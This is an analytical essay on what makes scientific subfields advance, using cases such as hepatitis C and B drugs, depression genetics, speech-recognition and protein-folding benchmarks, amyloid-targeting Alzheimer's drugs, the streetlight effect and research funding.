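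Medicine and education differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence for the theory. Differences within medicine are more convincing. Nelson wrote in 2002 that medical research was no more powerful than educational research where doctors could not reduce a treatment to a pill or a clear procedure, and mentioned obesity as a case where they could not isolate a treatment's effects. Drug companies have since developed an obesity treatment whose effects they can isolate. In a trial published in 2021, in which everyone received the same advice on diet and exercise, people who injected the drug semaglutide lost about 15% of their weight in 68 weeks, while people on a placebo lost 2.4%. This is what one would expect from Nelson's theory.

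Breast cancer fits the theory less well. Its treatments, such as surgery and drugs, are physical and fairly easy to specify, yet doctors disagreed for decades about which ones worked. Nelson counts this in the theory's favour, because the doctors lacked reliable feedback. That is reasonable, but it means well-specified treatments are not enough on their own.

### How dependence between parts slows improvement

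A complicated technique is easier to improve if people can change one part without disturbing the others. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) modeled this idea mathematically in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*. A technology in the model has n components, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Changing any component affects the costs of d components, including its own. At each attempt, an inventor picks a component at random, draws new costs for the d affected components, and keeps the change only if their total cost falls.

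Another number, γ, describes how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. Suppose γ = 1, which means that a new version is equally likely to have any cost between 0 and 1, and that every component already costs 0.1. If d = 1, a random draw is an improvement one time in ten. If d = 2, the two new costs must add up to less than 0.2, which happens one time in 50. If d = 10, the ten new costs must add up to less than 1, which happens about one time in 3.6 million.

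As the technology gets better, improvements also become rarer, and they do so faster when d is large. The average cost c changes with the number of attempts t approximately as

dc/dt = −K c^(γd + 1),

where K is a constant. The solution is

c(t) = c(0) (t/t₀ + 1)^(−1/(γd)),

where t₀ determines how long the slow initial phase lasts. After that phase, halving the cost takes 2^(γd) times as many attempts in total.

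For example, suppose γ = 1 and a team has finished the initial phase after making 1,000 attempts in its first year. At the same pace, halving the cost takes three more years (4,000 attempts in total) with few dependencies (d = 2), but more than a thousand years (1,024,000 attempts) with many (d = 10). The number of components does not affect the long-run rate, so a technology with a thousand nearly independent parts can eventually improve much faster than one with ten parts that all affect one another.

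In many industries, the cost of a product falls by about 20% each time the total number ever made doubles. If production is a fair measure of attempts, this corresponds to γd = 3.

In real designs, some components affect more parts than others. A component's cost can fall when an inventor changes that component or any other that affects it, and in the long run the easiest of these routes matters most. The component whose easiest route is hardest then limits the whole technology. McNerney and colleagues therefore replace d with

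d\* = maxᵢ minⱼ dⱼ,

where j runs over the components that affect component i, including i itself, and dⱼ is the number of components that j affects. If there is only one such bottleneck, the cost may hardly change for a long time and then drop suddenly. A long pause is therefore weak evidence that a problem is intractable.

The model assumes that inventors search at random, which they do not, and it omits the progress they often make by redesigning a technology so that its parts interact less. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge both limits. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) also criticizes models of this kind for ignoring the exchange between science and technology, which is central to Nelson's theory. Because γ is hard to measure separately, slow improvement may mean either that the parts depend heavily on one another or that each one is hard to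 improve. The model is more useful for explaining why separable parts matter than for forecasting a research field.

### Hepatitis C and hepatitis B

The hepatitis B and C viruses infect the liver and can cause cirrhosis and cancer, and many of the same specialists study both. Researchers discovered hepatitis B in the 1960s and hepatitis C only in 1989. They developed a hepatitis B vaccine by the early 1980s, but there is still no vaccine for hepatitis C. Yet doctors can now cure most people with chronic hepatitis C and very few with chronic hepatitis B.

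At first, virologists struggled to study hepatitis C because they could not grow it properly in cells, a task that Woerz, Lohmann and Bartenschlager (2009), in *Hepatitis C virus replicons*, call notoriously difficult. In 1999, Lohmann, Bartenschlager and their colleagues found a way around the problem. They took the virus's genetic material, RNA, from a patient and replaced the genes for the outer parts of the virus with a gene that protects cells from a toxic antibiotic. They put this shortened RNA, called a replicon, into liver cancer cells and added the antibiotic, so that only cells in which the replicon kept copying itself could survive. According to *Overcoming Hurdles in Hepatitis C Virus Research*, few colonies of cells survived, but those produced large amounts of viral RNA.

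Chemists could now add a compound to the cells and measure whether it reduced viral RNA. *The Inaugural Australian Centre for Hepatitis Virology Public Panel Discussion* credits the replicon with making it possible to screen millions of compounds. In 2011, regulators approved the first drugs that directly attacked the virus, initially for use alongside older medicines. Khan, Soni and Veerapu (2020), in *HCV Replicon Systems*, report that more than 90% of patients respond to drugs of this type. Most of these patients are cured, meaning the virus does not return after they stop treatment.

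The replicon would have been much less useful if hepatitis C had a different life cycle. *A Role for the Host DNA Damage Response in Hepatitis B Virus* explains that RNA does not last long, so blocking hepatitis C's replication for a limited time is enough to eliminate it. Hepatitis B, however, keeps a ring of DNA in the nucleus of liver cells, which the cells use to make new viral RNA. The standard drugs stop the virus from copying its genome but cannot remove or disable this ring, according to *Restoration of a functional antiviral immune response to chronic HBV infection*. The virus therefore usually returns when patients stop taking the drugs. Even people who recover from a short infection retain some of the DNA, which their immune systems have to suppress.

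Feedback alone does not explain the difference. Virologists could study hepatitis B replication in cells by the late 1980s, about a decade before the replicon. These experiments helped them find drugs against the later steps of the virus's life cycle, but revealed much less about the DNA ring. *Hepatitis B Virus Epsilon (ε) RNA Element* blames a lack of robust experimental systems for the gaps in knowledge of how the ring forms and breaks down. Better experiments would probably have helped, but they would not have turned a drug that blocks replication into a cure.

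In 1998, an outsider might well have expected faster progress on hepatitis B than on hepatitis C. Hepatitis B had a known cause, a vaccine, a way to test drugs in cells and a new antiviral pill, while hepatitis C researchers still lacked a good laboratory system. The most important reason to favour hepatitis C was that its virus has no long-lived DNA. Virologists knew this, but they could not know how soon somebody would find a way to test drugs against it.

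Hepatitis C also received more money. *Flat-Lined* (Guterman, 2009) found that the US National Institutes of Health spent about $106 million on it in 2007 and $42 million on hepatitis B, although hepatitis B affected about twice as many people worldwide. The gap was proportionally larger in Britain, where hepatitis C received 3.0% of spending on infectious-disease research and hepatitis B received 0.7%, according to *Hepatitis B virus infection as a neglected tropical disease*. Neglect may therefore have slowed hepatitis B research. But these figures date from after the replicon was developed, so hepatitis C may have received some of the money because research on it had better prospects.

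Hepatitis B treatment improved in 2026. In August, *GSK's Hibsago (bepirovirsen) approved in Japan as first and only functional cure* (2026) announced the first approval of a drug that makes cells destroy the virus's RNA. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in October. Patients inject the drug for up to 24 weeks while continuing their usual medicine, which some can later stop. The FDA (2026) reports that 19% of patients who received Hibsago still had the virus under control 24 weeks after stopping all treatment. With standard care, fewer than 1% achieve this after a year of treatment (Pinching, 2026, *FDA approves Hibsago for chronic hepatitis B*).

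Doctors call this result a functional cure, which means that tests find no viral surface protein and no measurable viral DNA in the blood for at least 24 weeks after treatment ends, though the DNA ring can remain in the liver. The US approval covers only adults without cirrhosis who have low levels of the surface protein and have taken antiviral medicine for at least six months. The drug carries warnings about serious liver reactions and low platelet counts. Most patients still have no cure, but researchers kept building on earlier results, so the field seems to have started slowly rather than stalled.

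### Candidate genes and genome-wide studies

Human geneticists have used two main methods to look for common genetic variants that make an illness more likely. In a candidate-gene study, researchers use a theory about the illness to choose a gene, then test whether patients carry a particular variant of it more often than healthy people. For depression, a popular choice was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants block. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues studied 847 New Zealanders and reported that people with a short version of the gene were more likely to become depressed after stressful events.

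Hundreds of studies of this and other candidate genes followed, with conflicting results. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most studied candidate genes for depression in samples of up to 443,264 people. As a group, these genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were. By the definition used here, this line of research had stalled, because researchers had produced many papers but others could not build on the findings.

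In a genome-wide association study, researchers test hundreds of thousands or millions of variants across the genome, rather than a gene chosen in advance, and usually try to repeat their findings in a separate sample. Because they run so many tests, they normally require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which chance alone would produce once in 20 million tests. This threshold is the usual 0.05 divided by a million, roughly the number of independent common variants.

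The older threshold of 0.05 was far too lenient for guesses about genes. Suppose that one in 1,000 proposed variants affects depression, and that a small study detects a real effect 20% of the time. Researchers who test 1,000 variants can then expect about 50 false positives and only 0.2 true ones.

Even a 20% chance of detection was optimistic. Suppose 30% of copies of a gene carry a certain variant, and each copy of the variant raises a person's odds of depression by 5%. A study of 400 patients and 400 healthy people would detect the effect at the 0.05 threshold only about 7% of the time, compared with 5% if the variant had no effect. Researchers would need about 80,000 patients and as many healthy people to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the genome-wide threshold.

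They eventually obtained such samples. In 2013 a consortium compared 9,240 people with depression to a similar number without it and found no variant that passed the threshold. A 2018 study with about 135,000 patients found 44 places in the genome associated with depression, and a 2025 study with nearly 690,000 patients found 697 associated variants.

By 2005 geneticists had catalogued much of the common variation in the human genome, and companies sold chips that could test hundreds of thousands of variants at once. These tools gave researchers a nearly complete list of the common variants they might need to consider. In *What Makes a Mature Science*, Slime Mold Time Mold argues that sciences mature when they identify the basic parts of their subject and the properties and rules of those parts. Genetics had done this unusually well, while psychiatrists still disagreed about whether depression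 was one illness or several.

The candidate-gene studies were quick and cheap, and many laboratories could run them in parallel, so they met Spescha's three conditions on the quantity of feedback. But the quality of the feedback was poor, because chance could produce a positive result almost as easily as a real effect, and positive results were easier to publish. The genome-wide studies were slower and more expensive, but their findings usually replicated.

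Money was therefore essential, but giving more of it to small studies would have achieved little. A British consortium spent about £9 million, more than any single candidate-gene laboratory could have paid, on a landmark 2007 study. It compared 14,000 patients, 2,000 for each of seven diseases, with 3,000 shared controls.

Even with the same method, some diseases were more tractable than others. In 2005, a genome-wide study of macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, needed only 96 patients and 50 healthy people to find an important gene, because one variant had an unusually large effect. For depression, researchers needed more than a thousand times as many patients. Nobody could have reliably predicted this difference, because the effect sizes were unknown until the studies were done.

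The genome-wide studies have been less successful at helping researchers explain and treat illness. Most of the variants they find lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins, and each usually has a tiny effect. Researchers often don't know which gene a variant influences. The subfield has moved quickly towards a reliable list of associations, but much more slowly towards new treatments for depression.

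### Questions fixed in advance

Geneticists made progress partly by changing their question. They stopped asking whether a particular gene caused depression through a particular mechanism and instead asked which variants were more common among patients. Hepatitis B researchers similarly aimed for a functional cure when removing all the viral DNA proved too hard. Some fields have much less freedom to change their questions, which may be one reason the human sciences seem harder than physics.

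A physicist who can't predict the path of every molecule in a gas can study its pressure, volume and temperature, which follow simple laws. Recessions may be equally hard to predict, but governments and central banks will still want economists to forecast them. Education researchers also have to study whether a policy helps children, even if another question would have a clearer answer.

This freedom could matter even if the questions in both fields were equally hard on average. Suppose the difficulty of each question is a random number between 0 and 1, and people judge a field by the easiest question it can answer. The expected difficulty of the easiest of n questions is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.1 for a field with nine fixed questions and 0.001 for a field that can choose among 999. The second field would look much more successful only because it had more questions to choose from.

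However, physicists also answered many of the questions they set out to answer, including how planets and falling objects move, how heat and electricity work, and what is inside an atom. If physics had advanced mainly by avoiding hard questions, more of these would still be open.

Physicists have succeeded on their field's central questions, although people tend to remember the questions they solved and forget the few they dropped. Johannes Kepler, for instance, tried to explain why there were exactly six planets by fitting geometrical solids between their orbits, but astronomers later found more planets and gave up on the question. Even supporters of the hypothesis expect it to explain only a modest part of the gap between physics and the human sciences.

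Changing the question can also defeat the purpose of the research. Nelson thought economists could make their science precise only by studying situations much simpler than the ones they cared about. Astronomers gave up Kepler's question about the six planets without losing much, but an exact theory of a simpler economy does little to help a central bank forecast inflation.

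## Shared tests and proxies: when feedback can be built and when it misleads

A badly designed aeroplane crashes, but the developers of a speech recognition program learn of its errors only if somebody compares its output with what the speaker said. Until the 1980s, each speech laboratory usually did this with its own recordings and scoring rules, so outsiders could not tell whose program was better. Researchers can supply the missing feedback by agreeing on a shared test, with common data and an agreed score for comparing competing groups. But if the score measures the wrong thing, they will get fast and reliable feedback on that instead of on what they meant to measure.

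### How the common task method works

In what the linguist Mark Liberman calls the common task method, organizers publish training data in which every example comes with the right answer. Competing teams use this data to build systems that predict the answers for new examples. A referee then runs the systems on test data that the teams have never seen and publishes the scores. Many contests repeat this every year or two with fresh test data. In *50 Years of Data Science*, Donoho (2017) considers this method the crucial and underrated reason for the success of predictive modelling.

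Because everyone starts from the same examples and faces the same questions, a higher score usually means a better method. The teams explain their methods after each round, so the next round starts from the best ideas. Donoho, following Liberman, reports that error rates in such contests tend to fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a floor that depends on the task and the data. At 10% a year, errors halve in about six and a half years. Most of the gain comes from many small improvements, few of which anyone would notice in a demonstration.

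The test data have to stay hidden because some systems do well by luck. Suppose 100 teams enter systems that are all right 90% of the time, and the test has 1,000 questions. The scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points, so the best of the 100 will score about 92.4% on average. On new questions, the winner's expected score is 90%. Teams that reused the same questions for years would keep changes that scored well by luck and mistake them for progress.

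### Speech recognition and language understanding

In 1969 John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, published a letter attacking speech recognition. He compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into petrol. Researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything definite from them. Pierce called the work "an experience, not an experiment". He also doubted that a machine could transcribe ordinary speech without something like a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research until Pierce left in 1971.

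That year DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a five-year programme. According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, the target was a system that could handle about 1,000 words from cooperative speakers in a quiet room and misinterpret less than 10% of what they said. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy met the target in 1976, interpreting 95% of its test sentences correctly. A system from the company BBN scored 44%, but its task was much harder, because its grammar allowed about 196 words at a typical point in a sentence and Harpy's only about 33. Nobody could tell from these scores which design was better, and DARPA did not fund a successor for several years.

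When DARPA resumed funding speech research in the mid-1980s, its programme manager Charles Wayne required funded groups to test their systems regularly on shared data. According to *Fairness and machine learning* (2021), graphs of falling error rates helped persuade sponsors, and the tests let researchers improve their systems in small steps, checking each one. Some researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour.

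The main score was the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the speaker said. A system that gets one word wrong and adds another in a ten-word sentence has an error rate of 20%. As systems improved, DARPA moved the tests from short questions about naval ships to newspaper articles read aloud, and then to telephone conversations between strangers.

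Around 1997 the best systems had an error rate of about 43% on these conversations, compared with about 4% for people. In 2016 a Microsoft system reached 5.9% on a later test of the same kind, which was about as good as professional transcribers. The error rate fell by an average of roughly 10% a year, but progress slowed in the 2000s and sped up around 2011, when researchers replaced part of the older statistical systems with neural networks, whose researchers had long struggled to get funding.

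Over the same decades, other researchers tried to make computers understand language by writing down the rules and facts it requires. In 1970 Terry Winograd's SHRDLU could discuss and move blocks in a simulated world, and its printed conversations looked impressive. Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that used outlines of typical events to interpret stories. One of these programs reported an earthquake after reading that the Pope's death had shaken the western hemisphere.

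Outsiders did test some of these programs. William Woods's LUNAR answered questions about Moon rocks, and in 1971 it handled 78% of 111 questions from visiting geologists without correction. But no other group had a program for the same questions, so nobody could learn whether a different design would have reached 60% or 95%. A program with hand-written rules for blocks was also of little use for questions about rocks. Language-understanding researchers had plenty of ideas but no common way to find out which ones worked beyond the examples they had chosen themselves.

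Shared tests probably explain only part of the difference. Nearly everyone accepts the same transcript of a recording, but people can disagree about whether a program has understood a story. Faster computers also helped statistical methods more than hand-written rules. DARPA's evaluations made the advantage of statistical speech recognition much harder to deny, but they did not produce the idea, which Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM had worked on since the 1970s.

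The contest format didn't automatically favour statistics either. From 1987, US government agencies ran similar contests in which programs extracted facts from military messages and news reports. Teams with hand-written rules did well in them for years. Pierce was right about the lack of experiments but wrong about what a machine would need to recognize speech. Speech recognizers became as accurate as human transcribers by learning which words tend to follow one another, long before any program understood conversations as people do.

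### Protein structure prediction

Biologists used the same approach for protein folding. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Measuring the shape can take months or years, so researchers wanted to predict it from the sequence of amino acids. In the early 1990s several groups reported good results, but they had mostly tested their methods on proteins whose shapes they already knew.

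In 1994 John Moult and colleagues started a contest called CASP to prevent this. Every two years, laboratories that are about to publish new structures first give the organizers the sequences. Teams submit predictions before anyone outside those laboratories has seen the structures, and independent assessors compare the two.

The main score, GDT, is the average of the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If those percentages are 40, 70, 85 and 95, the score is 72.5. A team therefore gets some credit for a roughly correct shape and can see how much it still has to improve. Organizers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental measurement.

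For the hardest proteins, the best team's typical score stayed around 40 from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2's median score was 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 overall. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, which biologists now use widely.

The decade of slow progress before 2016 suggests that a good test is not enough. CASP was then about as well designed as it is now, but the methods were too weak. AlphaFold 2 also needed about 170,000 measured structures to learn from, which laboratories had been depositing in a public database since 1971. The contest made the solution easy to recognize and hard to dispute. It had also shown for years how far away a solution was, which must have saved some biologists from relying on bad predictions.

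### What makes a proxy valid

CASP's score is close to the goal itself, because people who want to know a protein's shape care about how far a prediction is from it. Usually researchers have to use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for a goal they cannot measure directly. A proxy is valid if success on it should change one's belief about progress on the goal. If G means that a method advances the goal and S means that it succeeds on the proxy, then

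odds of G given S = odds of G × P(S | G) / P(S | not G).

Suppose one method in five helps. If helpful methods pass a test 80% of the time and useless ones 20%, a pass multiplies the odds that a method helps by four, from 1 to 4 to even, which raises the probability from 20% to 50%. If researchers then find ways to make useless methods pass 80% of the time too, a pass no longer changes the odds, and the probability stays at 20% however high the scores become.

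The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, when central banks were trying to control inflation through the money supply. He observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. This can happen even when nobody games the measure. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, because patients with many extra beats were more likely to die. A trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo in about 1,500 patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. In about ten months, 63 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 on the placebo. Suppressing the extra beats did not remove the underlying danger, and the drugs added new risks.

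The amount of viral RNA in hepatitis C is a much better proxy. The virus causes the liver damage, so a drug that permanently eliminates the virus removes the cause. Researchers need to know why a proxy correlates with the goal to know that it will still track the goal when they optimize for it. They can't learn this from a correlation among untreated patients.

### Amyloid plaques and Alzheimer's disease

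Two abnormal proteins accumulate in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Amyloid-beta forms plaques between the brain cells, and tau forms tangles inside them. John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out the amyloid hypothesis in 1992, which holds that the build-up of amyloid-beta starts a chain of events leading to tangles, dying cells and dementia. The best evidence for the hypothesis is genetic. Rare mutations that affect the production of amyloid-beta cause the disease in middle age, and a mutation discovered in Icelanders protects against it by reducing production. However, roughly a quarter of 70-year-olds with normal memory and thinking have plaques.

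The genetics made amyloid an attractive target, and it became easy to measure. In *Have We Misunderstood Amyloid?*, Yassine (2026) points out that brain imaging let researchers follow plaques in living people as they built up and were removed. A company could see on a scan whether its drug cleared plaques, but testing the drug's effect on dementia required following hundreds of patients for 18 months or more. Yassine suspects that drug companies moved too quickly from the rare inherited disease to the much more common form that begins in old age.

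The Alzheimer's antibody aducanumab removed much of the plaque in patients' brains in two almost identical trials. Patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo in one trial, but no more slowly in the other. None of the FDA's outside advisers supported the case that the drug worked. The FDA approved it in 2021 because it considered plaque removal reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Biogen, the manufacturer, discontinued the drug in 2024.

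Companies also published large trials of three other antibodies in 2022 and 2023. The scans use a scale where 0 is typical of a healthy young brain and 100 is typical of mild Alzheimer's disease. Doctors rated each patient's decline on an 18-point scale that covers memory, judgement and daily life.

| Antibody | Length of trial | Plaque level compared with placebo | Decline avoided (18-point scale) |
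|---|---|---|---|
| Gantenerumab, first trial | 116 weeks | 66 lower | 0.31 (possibly chance) |
| Gantenerumab, second trial | 116 weeks | 56 lower | 0.19 (possibly chance) |
| Lecanemab | 18 months | 59 lower | 0.45 |
| Donanemab | 76 weeks | 86 lower | 0.70 |

Lecanemab slowed decline by 27% on this scale. On the main scale of the donanemab trial, which runs from 0 to 144, patients lost 22% fewer points with the drug (10.2) than without it (13.1). Patients with less tau, who were probably at an earlier stage, lost 35% fewer (6.0 compared with 9.3). The drugs removed most of the plaque and prevented about a quarter of the decline. Experts disagree about whether patients or their families would notice the difference. Doctors often treat a change of one or two points on the 18-point scale as noticeable in an individual, but a small average difference can grow if the benefit continues.

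*Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (Nonino, Minozzi and colleagues, 2026) combined 17 trials of seven antibodies with 20,342 participants. After 18 months, treated patients scored 0.11 standard deviations better on cognitive tests, so the average treated patient did better than about 54% of those on placebo. The reviewers called this effect trivial and concluded that research should turn to other mechanisms. They also worried that side effects had revealed to some patients and doctors who was taking the drug, which could make even this small benefit look larger than it was. According to Cochrane's public summary of the review, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, scans showed brain swelling in 119 of every 1,000 treated patients and 12 of every 1,000 on placebo.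 Most trials did not report how many patients with swelling had symptoms.

Many Alzheimer's researchers objected. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that 15 of the 17 trials tested failed or withdrawn drugs, leaving one trial each for lecanemab and donanemab. Andrews, in *UK Dementia Research Institute responds to Cochrane review suggesting anti-amyloid Alzheimer’s drugs*, quotes several critics. Bart De Strooper said that averaging failures with successes hid the benefit of the only antibodies that had changed medical practice. Hardy, the co-author of the original hypothesis, argued that the successful drugs remove amyloid and the unsuccessful ones do not. Both have consulted for the makers of lecanemab and donanemab. Paul Morgan, who declared no conflicts, was more sympathetic to the review and thought that removing amyloid alone was not enough at this stage of the disease.

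The critics are right that the average is of little help in deciding whether a patient should take lecanemab. Several of the older antibodies hardly changed the plaques, so their failure is also weak evidence against the hypothesis. But Hardy's division is too simple. Gantenerumab lowered plaques by about as much as lecanemab and missed its goal in both trials, although it worked more slowly and brought only about a quarter of patients down to a normal level. Another drug, verubecestat, stopped cells from making most of their amyloid-beta. In a 2019 trial in people with early symptoms, those who took it did slightly worse on cognitive tests than those on placebo, perhaps because it also interfered with other proteins.

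A better defence is that the patients received treatment too late. Plaques begin to form ten or twenty years before symptoms, and by the time somebody is forgetful, the damage may continue even without the plaques. WashU's *Anti-amyloid drug shows signs of preventing Alzheimer’s dementia* describes a study of 73 people with mutations that almost guarantee the disease. The 22 who had no symptoms at the start and took gantenerumab for eight years on average cut their risk of developing symptoms by about half, though the plausible range is 3% to 71%. Blum calls this the most compelling evidence so far that removing amyloid early can delay the disease, but notes that the group was very small and that the researchers compared it with people outside the trial.

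One autopsy provides a little evidence about how removing amyloid might help. Penn Medicine's *Amyloid removal may reduce tau buildup and neurodegeneration in Alzheimer’s disease* (2026) reports that, in the brain of one trial participant, the regions that the drug had cleared of amyloid contained hardly any tau tangles. A larger test of early treatment, a trial of donanemab in people without symptoms, was still running as of September 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026).

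Amyloid may therefore be a cause of Alzheimer's and still be a poor proxy for treating people who already have it. A drug that clears plaques is somewhat more likely to help them than one that doesn't, but a scan greatly exaggerates the benefit. Doctors might eventually do better with tau. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reports that in a mid-stage trial of diranersen, which targets tau, patients at one dose level declined 38% less over 96 weeks than the placebo group. The difference was 1.09 points on the 18-point scale, more than in any of the antibody trials above, but promising Alzheimer's drugs have often failed in larger trials.

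### The streetlight effect

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where measurement is easy rather than where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from an old joke in which a drunk looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) argues that groups of sensible people can make this mistake even when their data are accurate.

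In one example from their model, five people choose among five projects in each of two periods, and everyone sees the results of the first period before choosing again. A project is worth 0 with probability 0.7, 6 with probability 0.1 and 15 with probability 0.2. People who choose the same project all receive its full value. If nobody knows anything at first, the five try different projects and then all move to the best one. Each can expect 3.6 in the first period and about 11.0 in the second, or 14.6 in total.

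Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. Someone who chooses it twice gets 12. Someone who tries an unknown project alone can expect 3.6 at first and 7.8 afterwards, for a total of 11.4. So nobody explores, and each person ends up with 12 instead of 14.6. If four of them had tried the unknown projects and shared what they found, the group would have averaged about 15.4 each. The information was useful, but nobody had a reason to do the exploring that would have benefited everyone else.

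Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this with 180 participants in Vienna, who played 20 rounds each in groups of five. Each of five mountains had a 60% chance of hiding a cheap topaz, a 20% chance of hiding a ruby and a 20% chance of hiding a valuable diamond. In some rounds, the experimenters revealed one gem at the start. When it was a ruby, participants explored far fewer of the remaining mountains, and in rounds with at least one diamond, the chance that someone found one was 56 percentage points lower than when no gem was revealed. Revealing a topaz made no clear difference. Because rubies were still worth having, revealing one reduced the group's earnings by only about 5%, so participants had little reason to notice that they were missing most of the discoveries.

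The same pattern may occur in genetics. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link between a gene called APOA1 and Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of one type of cholesterol. Much of the later work followed this lead, and nobody identified the gene that causes the disease, ABCA1, until 1999. Gardner syndrome, an inherited disease of the colon, received a similar number of publications, but early studies found only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991.

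To look for the pattern more generally, Hoelzemann and colleagues used a database that scores the evidence connecting genes to diseases. Among 4,760 diseases, they compared those whose best lead before 2000 was moderate with those whose best lead was weak. Diseases with a moderate lead were 10.5 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough, and it came 1.7 years later on average. These figures are from the paper's main results table; its abstract gives 16 points instead of 10.5. The effect was clear for diseases that few scientists worked on, but for those with many scientists, the estimate was too imprecise to show whether competition had removed it.

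Diseases with a moderate lead may have been harder to begin with. The researchers tried to rule this out by using the genes that humans share with mice. Geneticists tend to study these genes first because experiments on them are cheaper, so for some diseases they find moderate leads early as a matter of convenience. This method gave a much larger effect, with breakthroughs 60 percentage points less likely. But it relies on the share of a disease's mouse-related genes that are moderate leads, and a disease with many moderate genes may have fewer strong ones to find. The database's score also rises with the number of sources that support a link, so it partly measures how much attention the link has received. The laboratory experiment is better evidence that the effect exists, and the genetic data make it plausible that it affects real scientists.

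Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend that funders pay for "floodlights", meaning data that cover a whole subject, and give the Human Genome Project and the Landsat satellite images as examples. The genome-wide studies of depression had a similar advantage over the candidate-gene studies because they covered the whole genome.

### Speed and direction

A falling error rate shows that a subfield is improving quickly on its proxy, but it is evidence of progress towards the goal only if the proxy is valid. If methods' proxy scores and their contributions to the goal are both roughly normally distributed, with a correlation of ρ, then a method that scores s standard deviations above average on the proxy is expected to be ρs standard deviations above average on the goal. A subfield that gains two standard deviations on a proxy with ρ = 0.9 therefore has an expected gain of 1.8 on its goal. A gain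 of five on a proxy with ρ = 0.2 would look much better on a graph, but the expected gain on the goal is only 1.0.

Researchers can usually measure s every week, but to estimate ρ they must sometimes measure the goal itself. They have to keep repeating that measurement because the correlation may weaken as they optimize the proxy further. Speech researchers could do this easily by comparing a program's output with a transcript. Alzheimer's researchers needed trials that lasted 18 months and enrolled more than a thousand patients, and they learned from these trials, not from the scans, how little the patients gained. To estimate ρ for safety benchmarks, or for the scores of sparse autoencoders (tools that split a network's activity into simpler parts), alignment researchers would need a comparable measurement of whether a model can be trusted in use.

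## Funding and crowding: cause or consequence of progress

Colliders, genome-wide studies and Alzheimer's trials are all expensive, so subfields may advance mainly because they are funded. But funders also prefer subfields that are already advancing, so funding and progress would be correlated even if money made no difference. Hepatitis C research, for example, may have received some of its money because it was already advancing.

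Economists call this the simultaneity problem. In lecture slides on research funding, Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, starts from an equation of roughly this form:

log Y = a + β log X + ω + ε

Here Y is a subfield's output, X is its funding, ε is luck, and β measures the effect of funding on output. The subfield's promise, ω, biases estimates of β because funders can partly see it and a later analyst can't. Suppose that log X = ω + u, where u represents all other reasons for funding, is independent of ω, and has the same variance. An analyst who compares funding with output will then estimate β + 0.5 instead of β. Even if funding has no effect, subfields with twice the funding will produce about 41% more.

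Funders do seem able to recognize some of this promise. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* describes a study of US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants between 1980 and 2008. Among funded applications, those with a review score one standard deviation worse led to 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. This association remained after the researchers adjusted for the applicants' records and institutions.

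People who say that funding drives progress may mean that a subfield can't advance without it, that enough money will make any subfield advance, or that a little more money would speed up a subfield that already has some. One clear historical counterexample is enough to refute either of the first two claims, but measuring the effect of a little more money requires something closer to an experiment.

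### Neural networks and expert systems

In the 1960s, some AI researchers trained neural networks on examples, while others wrote facts and rules into their programs by hand. The two groups applied to many of the same funders. The best-known early network was the perceptron, which had one layer of adjustable weights. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed it with money from the US Navy.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their book *Perceptrons* that single-layer networks can't compute certain simple functions. Suppose a unit should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. It adds the weights of the inputs that are on, w₁ and w₂, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold θ. Each input alone has to trigger it, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so θ ≥ 0. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, and the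 unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on. A second layer solves the problem, but researchers had no widely known way to train one, and Minsky and Papert guessed that adding layers would be unproductive.

Neural network funding probably collapsed mainly because progress had slowed, though people often blame the book. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of those involved, found that several groups had already left the subject. One at the Stanford Research Institute, for instance, had switched to working on a robot that planned its movements using logic. The proof gave funders a good reason not to return.

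Researchers who wrote rules by hand had funding trouble too. Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess artificial intelligence, and published his report in 1973. Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but thought the work on general-purpose robots had achieved little. Methods that succeeded on toy problems failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities multiplied. A program that considers ten options at each of ten steps already faces ten billion sequences. Most British universities then lost much of their funding for artificial intelligence.

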